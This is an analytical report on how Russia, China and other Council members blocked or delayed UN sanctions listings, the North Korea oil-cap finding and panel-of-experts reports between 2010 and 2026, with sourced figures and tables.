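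Pakistan had defended the same kind of argument in 2019, when it said China was only insisting that Azhar's listing meet the technical criteria. The argument may be stronger in the Baloch case, where a link to Al-Qaida is far from obvious. Outsiders can't be sure, because the evidence the sponsors gave the committee is secret in both cases.

### The listings that passed

The 1718 Committee listed 27 ships on 30 March 2018 and three more on 16 October, less than seven weeks after Russia blocked the request about Gudzon and Primorye. Neither Russia nor China blocked any of the 30 listings. The committee's annual report doesn't give the ships' names, flags or owners, so it doesn't show whether any of them had ties to a Council member.

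The Patriot can be compared more directly with the two North Korean-flagged ships that allegedly received its oil, the Chong Rim 2 and the Chon Ma San. By August 2018 both were already on the UN list for other sanctions violations, but the committee could not list the Patriot, the Russian ship that allegedly supplied them. The evidence for the earlier listings was different and may have been stronger. Still, the obvious difference is the ships' nationality, which fits the suspicion that members protect their own companies.

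China doesn't seem to protect its partners' ships the way it protected Pakistan's Azhar, whose listing it held up until 2019. AFP describes China as North Korea's main trading partner, yet China allowed the committee to list North Korean vessels.

A disagreement over policy could also explain the objections of August 2018. By then China and Russia had become open to some sanctions relief for North Korea, while the United States wanted to keep up maximum pressure, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2018). This would explain why China objected to listing a Russian bank, and why two North Korean front companies stayed off the list along with it. It explains the October listings less well, because a member that opposed all new pressure would have stopped those too.

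In every blocked case here, the target was a company from the blocking state, an ally's militant, or a group whose listing would have embarrassed a partner. This doesn't prove that the members' stated reasons were insincere. A government with an interest in the outcome can still be right about the evidence, as Russia arguably was about five of the six ships.

### Why nobody can calculate a block rate

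In 2018 the 1718 Committee announced that it had listed 30 ships, and reporters learned of six others that it had failed to list. Nobody outside the committee knows how many more ships a member blocked that year, or how many the sponsors held back, so six out of 36, or 17%, is not a meaningful estimate of the share that members blocked.

The committee's annual report gives the date of each round of ship listings but does not mention the two requests that failed in August. The committee has to approve the report, so Russia could have blocked any mention of them.

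News of blocked proposals comes mostly from anonymous diplomats and from governments with a grievance. In September 2018 Nikki Haley, then the American ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of blocking the listing of Russian and Chinese companies, individuals and ships (Security Council Report, *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing*, 2018). India and Pakistan each had similar reasons to publicise the other side's holds. People have little reason to tell journalists about short holds over minor errors, such as a two-week hold over a misspelt name in the Congo file.

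The known cases therefore over-represent famous targets, rival powers and political motives. They would look this way even if most holds were routine questions that members soon settled. All of them involve permanent members, perhaps because holds by elected members attract less attention.

### National sanctions as a substitute

A government that can't get a target onto the UN list can still impose its own sanctions. The United States sanctioned the Russian companies and ships before it asked the committee to list them.

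The Sevastopol had been in the South Korean port of Busan for maintenance since 14 August. On 28 September the authorities stopped it from leaving and searched it. They found no breach of UN sanctions and released it on 2 October, according to Yi (2018), in *S. Korea frees Russian ship tied to N. Korea*. The day before, Russia had summoned the South Korean ambassador to protest, and some observers suspected that South Korea had given in. Even so, South Korea, a close ally of the United States, judged the ship by the UN's rules, and the American listing alone didn't oblige it to keep the ship in port.

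Private companies were more cautious. A Gudzon executive told Lee and Whong, in *US Sanctions Strand Russian Ship in South Korean Port*, that South Korea's large oil companies refused to sell the Sevastopol fuel because they feared American penalties. By December the ship had found a supplier and returned to Vladivostok, and other listed Gudzon ships had left South Korea without difficulty, according to Byrne (2018), in *Sanctioned Russian vessel leaves South Korea after finding fuel provider*. One of its sister ships, the Partizan, had refuelled in Busan on 12 September, three weeks after the American listing, according to a South Korean newspaper report cited in The Maritime Executive's *Russian Freighter Stuck Without Fuel Due to U.S. Sanctions*.

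American sanctions had some effect even in China, which had backed Russia in the committee. Gudzon said a shipyard in Nantong had refused to finish repairing the Neptun for fear of American sanctions, and that some of the crew had spent four months there instead of one. The Moscow Times' *Chinese Port Refuses to Service Stranded Russian Ship Over U.S. Sanctions Fears* (2018) gives only the company's side, and there was also a dispute about the bill.

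National sanctions can clearly hurt, but how much depends on which suppliers are afraid of the United States. They also hit a ship that South Korea had searched and cleared. Few governments could impose sanctions with the same effect. A fuel company in Busan has good reason to worry about losing access to American banks, but would probably pay little attention to a Pakistani sanctions list.

What national measures mainly lack is a legal hold on other states. A UN listing would have obliged every member state to freeze the two companies' assets, including Russia, where they were based. After the committee listed Azhar, Pakistan said that it would enforce the sanctions against him immediately, which it had no duty to do for a foreign government's list. (Whether it enforced them well is another matter.)

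National sanctions also rest on one government's judgement of the facts, so the target's government can dismiss them as political. Nebenzia called the American measures of August 2018 "illegal". He had said earlier, apparently in August 2017, that the United States should take such cases to the Security Council's committee, according to TASS's *UN envoy slams anti-Russian sanctions imposed over North Korea*. The United States took its 2018 case there a day after imposing its own sanctions, and Russia blocked it.

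## Why could the committee not say that North Korea had broken the oil cap in 2018?

In July 2018, a month before the dispute over the Russian ships, the United States asked the 1718 Committee to declare that North Korea had imported more fuel than the Council allowed. The request depended on whether more than 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum had reached the country since January. This was a question of quantity, whereas a listing often depends on whom somebody worked for. Russia and China stopped the committee from making the declaration, and did so again a year later.

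### A cap that counts what sellers declare

The UN Security Council set the cap in *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, after a North Korean missile launch. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), so Russia and China both voted for it. The United States estimated that North Korea had been importing 4.5 million barrels of refined products a year, as reported in BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017). The Council had set a limit of 2 million barrels in September 2017, and in December it lowered the limit to about a ninth of the estimated earlier imports.

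The cap is an exception to a ban on supplying refined petroleum to North Korea. The Council allows up to 500,000 barrels each calendar year, on three conditions. The supplying state must notify the committee every thirty days of the amount and of everyone involved in the sale. Nobody connected with North Korea's weapons programmes or with sanctions evasion may take part. The fuel must be exclusively for the livelihood of North Koreans.

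The committee's secretary notifies all UN member states when sales reach 75%, 90% and 95% of the cap. In the last notice, at 475,000 barrels, the secretary tells sellers to stop for the rest of the year. The resolution doesn't require the committee to agree before these notices go out, so on paper enforcement is automatic.

In practice the secretary counts only the fuel that governments report, so smuggled fuel is left out. Even South Korea, which had no wish to help the North's weapons programmes, left fuel out of the count. It sent more than 300 tons north in 2018 without notifying the committee, according to VICE, and said it had used the fuel only for joint projects. The panel of experts rejected this justification, NK News reported. The amount was less than half a percent of the cap, but it shows that the official count could miss even fuel that wasn't being smuggled at sea.

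Only Russia and China reported any sales. By 12 July 2018 the committee's website showed a total of about 14,000 tons, according to Reuters. The two countries reported in tons, while the cap is in barrels, and the committee had no agreed conversion factor. The right factor depends on the fuel, because a ton of petrol takes up more space than a ton of heavy fuel oil. The American submission used 7.7 barrels per ton, which makes the declared sales about 108,000 barrels, or 22% of the cap. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña (2020), in *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council*, quote the panel's range of 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for petrol. Across that range the share runs from 18% to 24%, so the official count was far below the level that triggers the first notice.

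### The American request

The United States based its claim on 89 calls by tankers at North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May 2018. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) reproduces the US submission, which lists the port, month, ship's name and deadweight tonnage (the weight the ship can carry) for each call. The United States thought it likely that the tankers were delivering fuel they had taken from other ships at sea. The Council bans such ship-to-ship transfers whatever the total amount of fuel.

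Some press reports misreported the 89 port calls as 89 tankers. The list contains 23 ships, most of which made several calls, and 71 of the calls were at Nampo, on the west coast.

The pictures covered only a small part of the list. Katzeff Silberstein's *North Korea likely did 89 illegal ship-to-ship transfers in 2018* says the submission included satellite images of four vessels delivering, or probably delivering, fuel at Nampo. The United States had also released photographs of eight transfers at sea, according to AFP's report in Newsweek Pakistan, *Confidential U.S. report accuses Pyongyang of violating sanctions with illegal oil imports*. Even if every picture showed a different delivery from the list, at least 77 of the 89 deliveries had no published image.

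The United States asked the committee to tell all member states in a public note that North Korea had breached the quota, and to order an immediate halt to all transfers of refined petroleum. The request combined a finding with a response that would have required Russia and China, the only countries with declared sales, to stop selling.

The members had until noon on 19 July to object. That day Russia and China placed a hold, according to RFE/RL's *Russia, China Block U.S. Bid At UN To Halt Fuel Deliveries*. The Russian mission asked for more information on "every single case of 'illegal' transfer", and the Chinese mission asked for facts that would let all states "study and make judgment". The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, publicly confirmed the next day that the two countries had blocked the request, NK News reported.

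Diplomats expected the hold to last at least six months, until mid-January 2019 or later. The quota runs by calendar year, so by then it would be too late to stop any sales under the 2018 quota.

### What the 89 port calls add up to

Nobody had measured the cargoes, so the United States estimated them from the size of the ships. The deadweight tonnages for the 89 calls add up to about 197,350 tons. At 7.7 barrels to the ton, that is a total capacity of 1.52 million barrels, or roughly 17,100 barrels per call. The submission gives three scenarios, in which the tankers were on average a third full, half full, or 90% full. The United States treated 90% as fully loaded.

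For each scenario, the table shows how many average-sized calls the committee would have had to reject to bring the total below 500,000 barrels. The right-hand columns add the declared 14,000 tons.

| Average load | Barrels from the 89 calls | Calls to reject | Barrels with declared sales | Calls to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 506,529 | 2 | about 614,000 | 21 |
| Half | 759,794 | 31 | about 868,000 | 44 |
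| 90% | 1,367,629 | 57 | about 1,475,000 | 64 |

Without the declared sales, the total in the one-third scenario exceeds the cap by only 6,529 barrels. An average call at that load delivers 5,691 barrels, so if two calls were counted by mistake, the total without them would fall below the cap. A single mistake would be enough if the ship were large. The tanker Wan Heng 11, for example, called at Nampo in March and again in April, and at a third of its capacity each call accounts for about 12,800 barrels.

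The total also depends on rounding and on the conversion factor. In July the United States divided the tonnages by three, but in a later paper it multiplied them by 0.33. Multiplying the July tonnages by 0.33 gives about 501,500 barrels, which removes more than three quarters of the margin over the cap. Converting at 7.6 barrels to the ton instead of 7.7 puts the one-third scenario just under the cap. The 89 calls reach 500,000 barrels at an average load of 32.9%, which suggests that the United States chose a third because it was the lowest round figure that still produced a breach, and not as an estimate of how full the ships were.

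Adding the declared sales makes the claim much sturdier. The tankers then need an average load of only about 26%. The dispute about tons and barrels also stops mattering, because even at 6.4 barrels to the ton, the lowest factor in the panel's range, the one-third scenario plus the declared sales comes to about 511,000 barrels. (If some of the 89 calls brought declared cargoes, adding them would count the same fuel twice, so this is the most favourable version of the sum.)

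### Was it reasonable to ask for proof of every case?

Russia and China had good grounds for asking questions in July. A tanker entering port may be moving fuel along the coast or unloading one cargo in two places, rather than arriving from a secret transfer at sea. The Sam Ma 2 appears three times in April, twice at Chongjin and once at Hamhung, and the submission counts each call as a separate delivery. There were images for at most a dozen cases, and two errors would have been enough for the lowest scenario to no longer show a breach. A careful government could well have wanted more evidence.

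But the United States did not need information on every case to support its claim. It claimed that the total exceeded the cap, which could be true even if several of the reported tanker calls were wrong. It is also hard to believe that the tankers averaged only a third of their capacity, since a captain who risks a banned transfer at sea has every reason to fill the ship. If they were half full and the declared sales count, the total would fall below the cap only if at least 44 of the 89 calls were false.

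The committee could have tested that without investigating all 89 calls. It could have picked ten at random and asked the United States to substantiate them. If 44 of the 89 were false, the chance that all ten would be genuine is less than one in a thousand. This check would have limited how much intelligence the United States had to reveal, and it would have taken weeks. There is no public sign that any member proposed it.

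The panel of experts could take most of a year to fully prove a single transfer. When it investigated the Shang Yuan Bao, a Panama-flagged ship suspected of passing fuel to the North Korean tanker Paek Ma on 18 May 2018, it wrote to Panama in August and received an answer in November. The ship's manager called the episode "a big misunderstanding" and claimed that the vessel had been supplying drinking water through its fuel hoses. Sierra Leone never replied to the panel's letters about another ship, the Xing Ming Yang 888. At this pace nobody could document 89 transfers before the end of the year, so any claim about an annual quota was unlikely to meet the standard that Russia set in July in time.

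Russia also had a stake in what it was asking about. It sold fuel to North Korea, and AFP reported that the American information implicated the Patriot, the Russian tanker in the August dispute. According to that information, the Patriot had passed fuel on 10 April to another tanker, which reached Nampo five days later. The panel's report identifies the receiving ship as the Wan Heng 11, the largest on the American list.

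### What the panel concluded

On 30 July Russia wrote to the panel that, in the panel's paraphrase, the cap "had not been officially reached" according to the reported numbers, so there were no grounds for suspending sales. The official count was below the cap, but the two governments were talking about different totals.

On 17 September the United States reported 59 more port calls, made between 1 June and 18 August, which brought the total to 148. It also submitted more images, including three sequences that each showed a North Korean tanker going from port to a meeting at sea and back. Three other images showed tankers at Nampo that the United States described as fully loaded, though it had chosen which ones to show.

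By then even the lowest scenario, which assumed tankers were one-third full, put deliveries well above the cap. If the tankers in the 59 new calls were the same average size as those in the first 89, they delivered about 842,000 barrels in total under that scenario, and the committee would have had to reject about 60 of the 148 calls to get below the cap. The American paper also claimed that full loads would come to almost six times the quota. With the same average tanker size, they come to about four and a half times, closer to the "four times the annual quota" in another American statement that month, which NK News quoted. The higher figure would be right only if the later tankers were much larger. The discrepancy doesn't bring North Korea under the cap, but it didn't help the credibility of the estimates.

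Russia replied on 21 September that the American information was "fragmentary", that computer modelling was not enough to justify ending all sales, and that the committee needed a full investigation and conclusions from the panel. Russia was now demanding more than in July, when it had asked the United States for details. Its new position also left the decision to a panel it had just criticised for relying on American intelligence.

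The committee received the panel's conclusions on 1 February 2019, a month after the 2018 quota had expired. The panel wrote that it "lacks the definitive evidence to conclude that the cap has been breached". Yet in the summary of the same report, it described a massive increase in illegal ship-to-ship transfers that made the sanctions ineffective by "flouting the caps". The experts evidently believed that North Korea was importing far more than it was allowed to, but they declined to formally find a breach.

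There was strong evidence of at least one very large delivery. On 28 October 2018 the Yuk Tung, a tanker that the committee had already listed, took on 57,623 barrels worth $5.7 million from another ship. That is more than 11% of the annual cap, and over three times the full capacity of an average tanker on the American list. The Yuk Tung had been broadcasting the identity of a sister ship anchored off West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away, which deceived a major oil trader, its banks and an insurer. Counting only known North Korean tankers will miss some of the fuel, so not all the errors in the American method inflated the total.

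The panel's choice of the word "definitive" probably decided the outcome. An estimate based on the size of ships can never be definitive, but the evidence on 2018 as a whole was more than enough to show that North Korea had more likely than not broken the cap. Panels have no common standard of proof, so the experts could have used either standard.

### The same dispute in later years

In June 2019 the United States tried again with 25 other countries, and Russia and China objected before the deadline. An unnamed Council diplomat told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Diplomat, that North Korea was believed to have obtained 3.5 million barrels in 2018, seven times the limit. The diplomat didn't explain the figure. If the figure is right, North Korea still imported more than three quarters of what it bought before the caps.

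According to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, Russia and China had declared 41,459 tons for the same year, which is about 319,000 barrels at the American conversion factor. The estimate was eleven times that amount. Estimates also exceeded declarations in later years, although they cover different periods and come from different sources.

| Year | Declared sales, in barrels | Estimated imports, in barrels |
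|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 319,000 | 3.5 million |
| 2019 | about 433,000 | already over 500,000 by June |
| 2020 | about 133,000 (January to August) | 600,000 to 1.6 million (January to May) |
| 2021 | just over 38,000 | at least 525,000 |

The 2020 estimate came from 43 states, which reported 56 illicit shipments to the committee that July, with satellite images of 20 of them. Their total included the declared sales. Russia and China again questioned the evidence and added that any attempt to convert their figures into barrels was "ill-founded" because the committee had not agreed on a conversion rate.

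Germany's ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, who chaired the committee in 2019 and 2020, had spent much of his time on the rate for converting tons into barrels. In November 2020 he took the matter to the Council, then told journalists that Russia and China were stalling and "politicising this topic". A spokesperson for China's mission answered that the resolution didn't specify a unit of measurement and that the talks involved "complicated technical issues", according to Reuters (2020). The claim about units is odd, since the Council set the cap in barrels. As Talmon and Dickmann-Peña point out, oil companies, including Chinese and Russian ones, convert tons into barrels every day, and neither government ever proposed a rate of its own.

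Talmon and Dickmann-Peña conclude that Russia and China used the conversion issue to prevent the final notice, which would have stopped all sales. This seems right about the motive but gives the conversion rate too much weight. In 2019, the year with the highest declared sales, the two countries reported 56,207 tons. Even at 8.4 barrels to the ton, that is about 472,000 barrels, just short of the 475,000 that trigger the final notice. An agreed rate would probably have produced a 75% notice that year, and perhaps a 90% notice, but it would not have stopped any declared sales. To issue the final notice, the secretary would have needed to count the smuggled fuel as well.

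After four years, the committee adopted conversion rates for five types of fuel, plus a general rate for unspecified products, and converted the earlier reports into barrels, according to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate*. But this did not end the disagreement over imports. Fifty countries said North Korea had exceeded the cap for 2021, while China and Russia remained unconvinced, according to NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*.

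### Was the cap broken?

North Korea almost certainly imported more than 500,000 barrels in 2018. It had probably passed that amount by the end of May, though one could honestly doubt it. By mid-August, with four months of the year still left, denying it meant believing that most of the tankers were nearly empty or that some 60 of the port calls were innocent.

The number of governments endorsing the claim grew from one in 2018 to 50 for 2021, but this growth adds less evidence than it seems to. Few countries can track tankers in the East China Sea by satellite, so most of the 50 were presumably trusting the same evidence from a few states. Their signatures show confidence in that source rather than independent observations.

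It was also legally unclear whether smuggled fuel counted towards the cap. On the American reading of the resolution, all fuel reaching North Korea counts towards the 500,000 barrels. On a narrower reading, the cap limits only the lawful exception to the general ban, meaning sales that governments have reported and that meet the other conditions. North Korea would then have violated the resolution with every smuggled barrel, but nobody would have exceeded the cap. The American reading better fits the cap's purpose, since the Council wanted to limit how much fuel the country had. Russia's letter of July 2018 points towards the narrower reading but doesn't spell out the argument.

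### Who could say so?

Governments could announce a breach, and dozens did. The panel could report a breach to the committee, but its conclusion would not have been binding. The secretary could send notices to every member state without asking for consent, but only on the basis of declared sales. The 1718 Committee had the authority to look beyond declared sales because its mandate covers alleged violations, but it needed Russia and China to agree before it could use that authority.

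The Council had therefore made the notices automatic for the figures that sellers controlled, and required consensus for everything else. It had told the panel to monitor compliance closely, but had not provided for the secretary to act on the panel's estimate.

The United States made agreement harder by asking the committee, in a single note, to declare the cap broken and to halt sales. In its letter of September 2018, Russia argued that the evidence was insufficient to justify ending sales completely, which is an objection to the response. If the committee had first considered only whether North Korea had passed 500,000 barrels, Russia and China would have had less reason to contest the number. They might well have contested it anyway, because even a finding without a call to halt sales would have been embarrassing and, on the American reading, would have made their further sales unlawful.

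### What follows legally if nobody may say so?

Russia maintained that without a notice from the secretary, exports to North Korea were "fully in line" with the sanctions. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña accept this as the legal result. The position is defensible, because a refinery in Vladivostok can't know how much fuel smugglers have delivered in the Yellow Sea and needs some public signal of when to stop. But a state that can block the signal can then keep its own sales legal.

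The resolution doesn't clearly make the limit depend on an announcement. The Council allowed up to 500,000 barrels and described the notices as a way to inform states of the total. The United States read the exception as ending when imports reached the limit, which would make later Russian and Chinese sales unlawful even without an announcement. But no court rules on such questions, so the sellers could act on their own interpretation at little risk.

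A port authority with reasonable grounds for suspicion could seize a smuggler's ship in 2018 without a notice from the committee. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña suggest that the missing notice also gave smugglers leeway, since states must seize only ships involved in prohibited activities and the exports were not formally prohibited, but this is less convincing. Ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels were illegal regardless of the total, and the UN Security Council lists no exemption from that ban. Undeclared sales of any size also failed to meet the reporting condition.

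The hold mainly let the declared trade continue. Russia and China had reported about 14,000 tons when the United States made its request, and they reported about 27,000 more (roughly 211,000 barrels) over the rest of the year. If the diplomat's estimate of 3.5 million barrels is right, those later deliveries were only 6% of what North Korea imported in 2018, so a halt would have reduced its fuel supply very little unless it also made smuggling harder.

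## How have the reports on North Korea and Libya been delayed, edited and leaked?

In August 2018, while the American request about the oil cap was on hold, Russia also put a hold on the panel of experts' midterm report on North Korea. The experts changed their text, and the United States then refused to let the UN publish the changed version. Two years later, Russia and China blocked publication of a report on Libya. Journalists had already seen both reports, so the main accusations came out, but readers had no official text to check them against.

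### From draft to public document

A panel largely decides for itself how much evidence an accusation needs. According to Kapoor, the UN's Office of Legal Affairs reportedly advises panels to find two independent, verifiable sources for each allegation, but it isn't clear whether they always do.

The panel then gives the report to its committee in confidence. The members discuss it and may send comments, which the experts can accept or ignore. The same fifteen governments then receive it again as the Security Council. Finally, the UN edits and translates the report and publishes it as a numbered document. Members can intervene at every stage.

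| Stage | What happens | What a member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Secretariat proposes experts to the committee | Object to a candidate without giving a reason |
| Investigation | The panel writes to governments and visits some of them | Ignore the letters, or choose which intelligence to share |
| Discussion in the committee | Members read the confidential text and comment on it | Ask for changes, or place a hold |
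| Submission to the Council | The report goes to the Council by a set date | Argue that it should not go forward |
| Publication | The UN issues the report if no member objects | Object |

The Council gives its panels a deadline for submitting reports. In February 2020, for example, it told the Libya panel to deliver an interim report by 15 September and a final report by 15 March 2021 (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Measures against Illicit Export of Petroleum from Libya* (2020)). But it has never specified whether the Libya reports should then become public (Security Council Report's *Libya Sanctions* (2020)). A member can therefore block publication just by objecting, but to keep a report from the Council it has to get round the Council's deadline.

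A member that delays a report may still let the UN publish it later, but a refusal can keep it confidential permanently. Pressure on the experts to change a report works largely because members can refuse publication. A government can threaten to block the report unless the experts remove a passage, leaving them to choose between a weaker public report and none. Someone can also leak the text to a journalist without anyone's consent.

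Outsiders can find it hard to tell delay from pressure. If a report comes out a month late, a member may have needed that time to read it, or may have spent it arguing with the experts over a paragraph.

### The North Korea report of 2018

The panel delivered its midterm report to the 1718 Committee on 3 August 2018, and within days the Associated Press had a summary. The experts wrote that North Korea was continuing its nuclear and missile programmes, and was using transfers at sea to receive far more fuel and to sell coal. They also described attempts to sell weapons to armed groups abroad, including the Houthi rebels in Yemen, and alleged that some of the smuggled fuel had come from Russian ships.

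On 20 August the members discussed Russia's diplomatic note of 15 August, and the committee met again on 24 August. The note isn't public, so we can't rule out that it was about something else, although the timing suggests it wasn't.

The Council discussed the committee's work behind closed doors on 30 August, the day after Russia blocked the listing of its ships. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, then confirmed to reporters that the report was on hold. He said Russia disagreed with "certain elements of the report" and with "the conduct of the business itself", according to BSS's *Russia blocks publication of UN report critical of N. Korea* (2018). Lederer reported that he refused to say which elements.

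Other members apparently didn't know either. Nearly four weeks after they received the report, Karen Pierce, the British ambassador and the Council's president that month, announced an informal meeting for the next day to find out exactly what Russia objected to. She added that the panel was independent and called it "an interesting question" whether anyone should be objecting to its report, according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* (2018).

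Russia's reasons came out bit by bit. A diplomatic source told AFP that Russia objected to a passage claiming that North Korea had exceeded its oil import cap. Nebenzia publicly complained about "regular leaks" of committee information, and Russia asked the Secretariat to investigate them, according to Security Council Report. Diplomats also said Russia was angry that the panel had relied so much on American intelligence.

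The complaint about intelligence is the most serious. A panel has no satellites or informants of its own, so it depends on what governments choose to share, and a government can select evidence that incriminates its rivals. If the experts accused a Russian company based on a single American file, they didn't have the two independent sources that the UN's lawyers recommend. It is impossible to say whether they did this without seeing the August text. The complaint about leaks is weaker, because a leak has no bearing on whether the findings were true, and a hold on the official text couldn't undo it.

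The report went to the Council on 7 September, the last day the Council's resolution allowed. By then the experts had apparently accepted some of Russia's proposed amendments. The UN had to wait two days for objections before releasing the report to the other member states. The United States objected, so the report was not released outside the Council.

On 13 September Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, accused the panel of "caving to Russian pressure" and called the changes "a stain" on its work. She wanted the panel to release the original report. Four days later, at a Council meeting the United States had requested, she said Russia had threatened to block the report unless the experts removed the evidence against Russia. She said this left the United States no choice but to stop "the tainted report" (Besheer, 2018, *US: Russia 'Cheating' on North Korea Sanctions Implementation*).

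Nebenzia replied that the first version had not been objective or impartial, and that the experts had accepted comments from Russia and some other members. He then asked whether the United States wasn't now pressing the experts to change their opinion. He had a point, because the United States was publicly demanding that an independent panel withdraw the version it had submitted. But the United States wanted the experts to restore their original text, while Russia, by most accounts, had wanted them to remove accusations against Russians.

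#### What the experts removed

Nobody outside the committee can say exactly what changed. Haley told the Council that the new version omitted the Russian violations. One anonymous diplomat said only that the experts had removed "some references to Russians" accused of breaching sanctions (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Accuses Russia of Covering Up Breaches of N.Korea Sanctions* (2018)). The diplomat's narrower claim is safer to rely on, since Haley was making a case against Russia. The panel's chair did not immediately respond to questions, so it isn't known whether the experts thought they were correcting mistakes or making concessions to get the report published.

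The passage on the oil cap may have changed too. If AFP's source was right, the experts claimed in August that North Korea had exceeded the cap. In their next report, six months later, they wrote that they lacked definitive evidence of this. They may have given way to Russia or reassessed the evidence, or the source may have exaggerated what they wrote in August.

#### Did the UN ever publish it?

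The UN does not seem to have issued either version. At the end of October the members still could not agree on publication, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). In the committee's annual report, the UN Security Council gives a document number for the panel's final report of March 2018 but none for the midterm report.

In 2019 the UN published the panel's next final report, the first official account of those months, which covered the Patriot's alleged delivery. Russia therefore didn't keep that accusation out of the public record for long. But that report can't show what the experts believed in August 2018, before Russia sent its amendments.

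It is a close call whether the United States was right to object. Accepting the edited version would have rewarded Russia for using a hold to get accusations removed, and every other accused member would have learned to do the same. But most of the report was about North Korea, and the American objection kept all of that from the other UN members too. The committee could have published the original text with Russia's objections attached. This would have met both complaints better than publishing nothing, but none of the public accounts mentions such a proposal.

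### The Libya interim report of 2020

The Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in 2011. By 2020 the country had a UN-supported government in Tripoli and a rival administration in the east, allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar. His forces had spent more than a year trying to take the capital, and foreign governments armed both sides. The Libya panel described the arms deliveries in an interim report dated 20 August 2020, and the Associated Press had seen a copy by early September.

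The experts accused five foreign states of violating the embargo: Turkey and Qatar, which backed the government in Tripoli, and the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Jordan, which backed Haftar. According to KSAT's *Russia, China block release of UN report criticizing Russia* (2020), an Associated Press story, the experts also named 11 companies, including the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company that had sent mercenaries to fight for Haftar. They wrote that the embargo remained "totally ineffective" and faulted Egypt and Syria, along with the warring parties and their backers, for not inspecting suspicious ships and aircraft.

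Germany, which chaired the 1970 Committee, wanted to publish the report, but Russia and China objected. On 25 September Germany took the dispute to the Security Council. Günter Sautter, Germany's deputy ambassador, said beforehand that publication would contribute to "naming and shaming" the violators. The Council discussed the dispute in private, and diplomats said afterwards that Russia and China had again blocked the release.

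According to Talmon (2021), in *Germany faces difficulties as chair of the Libya Sanctions Committee*, Russia argued that publication would set a precedent and that much of the report consisted of allegations taken from the press. Russia was right about the precedent, because since 2011 the UN had published the Libya panel's final reports, usually without parts of the annexes, and kept its interim reports confidential. Russia and China were defending the usual practice, which Germany was trying to change, so the case is less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. Sautter replied that other sanctions committees did publish such reports. Evidence that foreign states were ignoring the embargo also seems like a good reason to depart from the usual practice.

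The objection to press sources is reasonable by itself, but two years earlier Russia had attacked the North Korea panel for relying on secret intelligence. A panel that may use neither newspapers nor intelligence has little left except its field visits and what the accused governments choose to admit.

Russia was the only one of the five states with a seat on the Council. Its refusal protected the other four as well, because it kept the official findings against them confidential. Two of them, Turkey and Qatar, were arming the other side in the war.

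On 19 November, Germany was due to brief the Council on the committee's activities, but had to cancel because one member would not agree even to what Germany called "a mere factual account" of events since September. Germany didn't name the member, but Talmon thinks it was Russia. On 16 December, two weeks before Germany left the Council, Sautter summarised some of the panel's findings in a speech there, mentioning the Wagner Group, Syrian mercenaries, and arms from Turkey and the Emirates. This put the accusations in the Council's records, but as a German statement rather than as the panel's evidence.

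Germany doesn't seem to have asked the Council for a formal vote. Publishing a report looks like a procedural matter, which no member can veto, although Russia could have disputed that.

The official account was published in the panel's final report in 2021. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report: Libya Arms Embargo 'Totally Ineffective'*, the experts repeated and strengthened their accusations, now estimating that up to 2,000 Wagner fighters had gone to Libya, and saw no sign that they were leaving. The refusal of September 2020 had delayed the official account by about half a year. By the time it came out, the warring sides had signed a ceasefire, so the findings were too late to put pressure on anyone during the fighting.

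### The Libya report of 2026

The panel's latest final report also leaked, although there is no public evidence that any member held it up. The experts had to submit it by 15 March 2026, and the 1970 Committee discussed it on 24 March. It was still unpublished when Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out. The Libyan outlet Alwasat quoted from a draft on 31 March. Middle East Eye's *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms* described the full 288-page report and gave 9 April as the planned release date.

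The UN missed that date by about ten days. ABC News' *Libya fueled war in Sudan with Colombian mercenaries and equipment* reported that the text came out on a Sunday, while Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) said Monday. Those days would be 19 and 20 April. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) dates publication to 24 March, but that was the day the committee discussed the report. Editing and translation can easily take an extra ten days, so the delay isn't evidence of a hold.

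The experts found that Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye had breached the arms embargo, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). They also traced armoured vehicles that had reached Libya from the United Arab Emirates despite a European naval mission, and described very large-scale illegal oil exports.

Pakistan was an elected member of the Council in 2026, so it sat on the committee that discussed these findings and could have objected to publication, as Russia had in 2020. It may have complained in private, but the UN published the report with Pakistan still on the list of violators. Accused members evidently don't always use their power to block. Pakistan may have thought a refusal pointless once the text had leaked, or it may have judged that a row over the report would attract more attention than the finding. Blocking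 the report would also have broken with practice, because the UN has normally published the Libya panel's final reports. Russia could appeal to practice in 2020 because the report it blocked was an interim one.

### China and the United States in earlier disputes

China did much the same over Darfur, in western Sudan, where the Council had imposed an arms embargo in 2005. In October 2010 the Sudan panel told the committee that Sudanese forces had used more than a dozen types of Chinese ammunition against rebels in Darfur over the previous two years. The experts also found recently made Chinese shell casings where unidentified attackers had fired on peacekeepers, according to Sudan Tribune's *China threatens to block UN report on Sudan*. China denied knowingly supplying arms for use in Darfur and threatened to block the report unless the panel changed the wording.

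On 20 October, China argued in the committee that the report should not go to the Council, two diplomats said in *Diplomats: China tries to block Sudan report*. The attempt failed, according to Sudan Tribune's *China fails to block UN report on Sudan* (2010). Although the committee works by consensus, China's consent probably wasn't needed because the Council itself had ordered the panel to report. A week later the findings were still confidential, and readers learned of them from a copy that Reuters had seen, described in the Mail & Guardian's *UN catalogues Sudan arms breaches in Darfur* (2010).

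China had more success with the North Korea panel's final report for 2010–2011. The UN didn't publish it because of concerns China had raised in the committee, according to Security Council Report. Russia's 2018 hold on the midterm report therefore had a precedent in the same committee.

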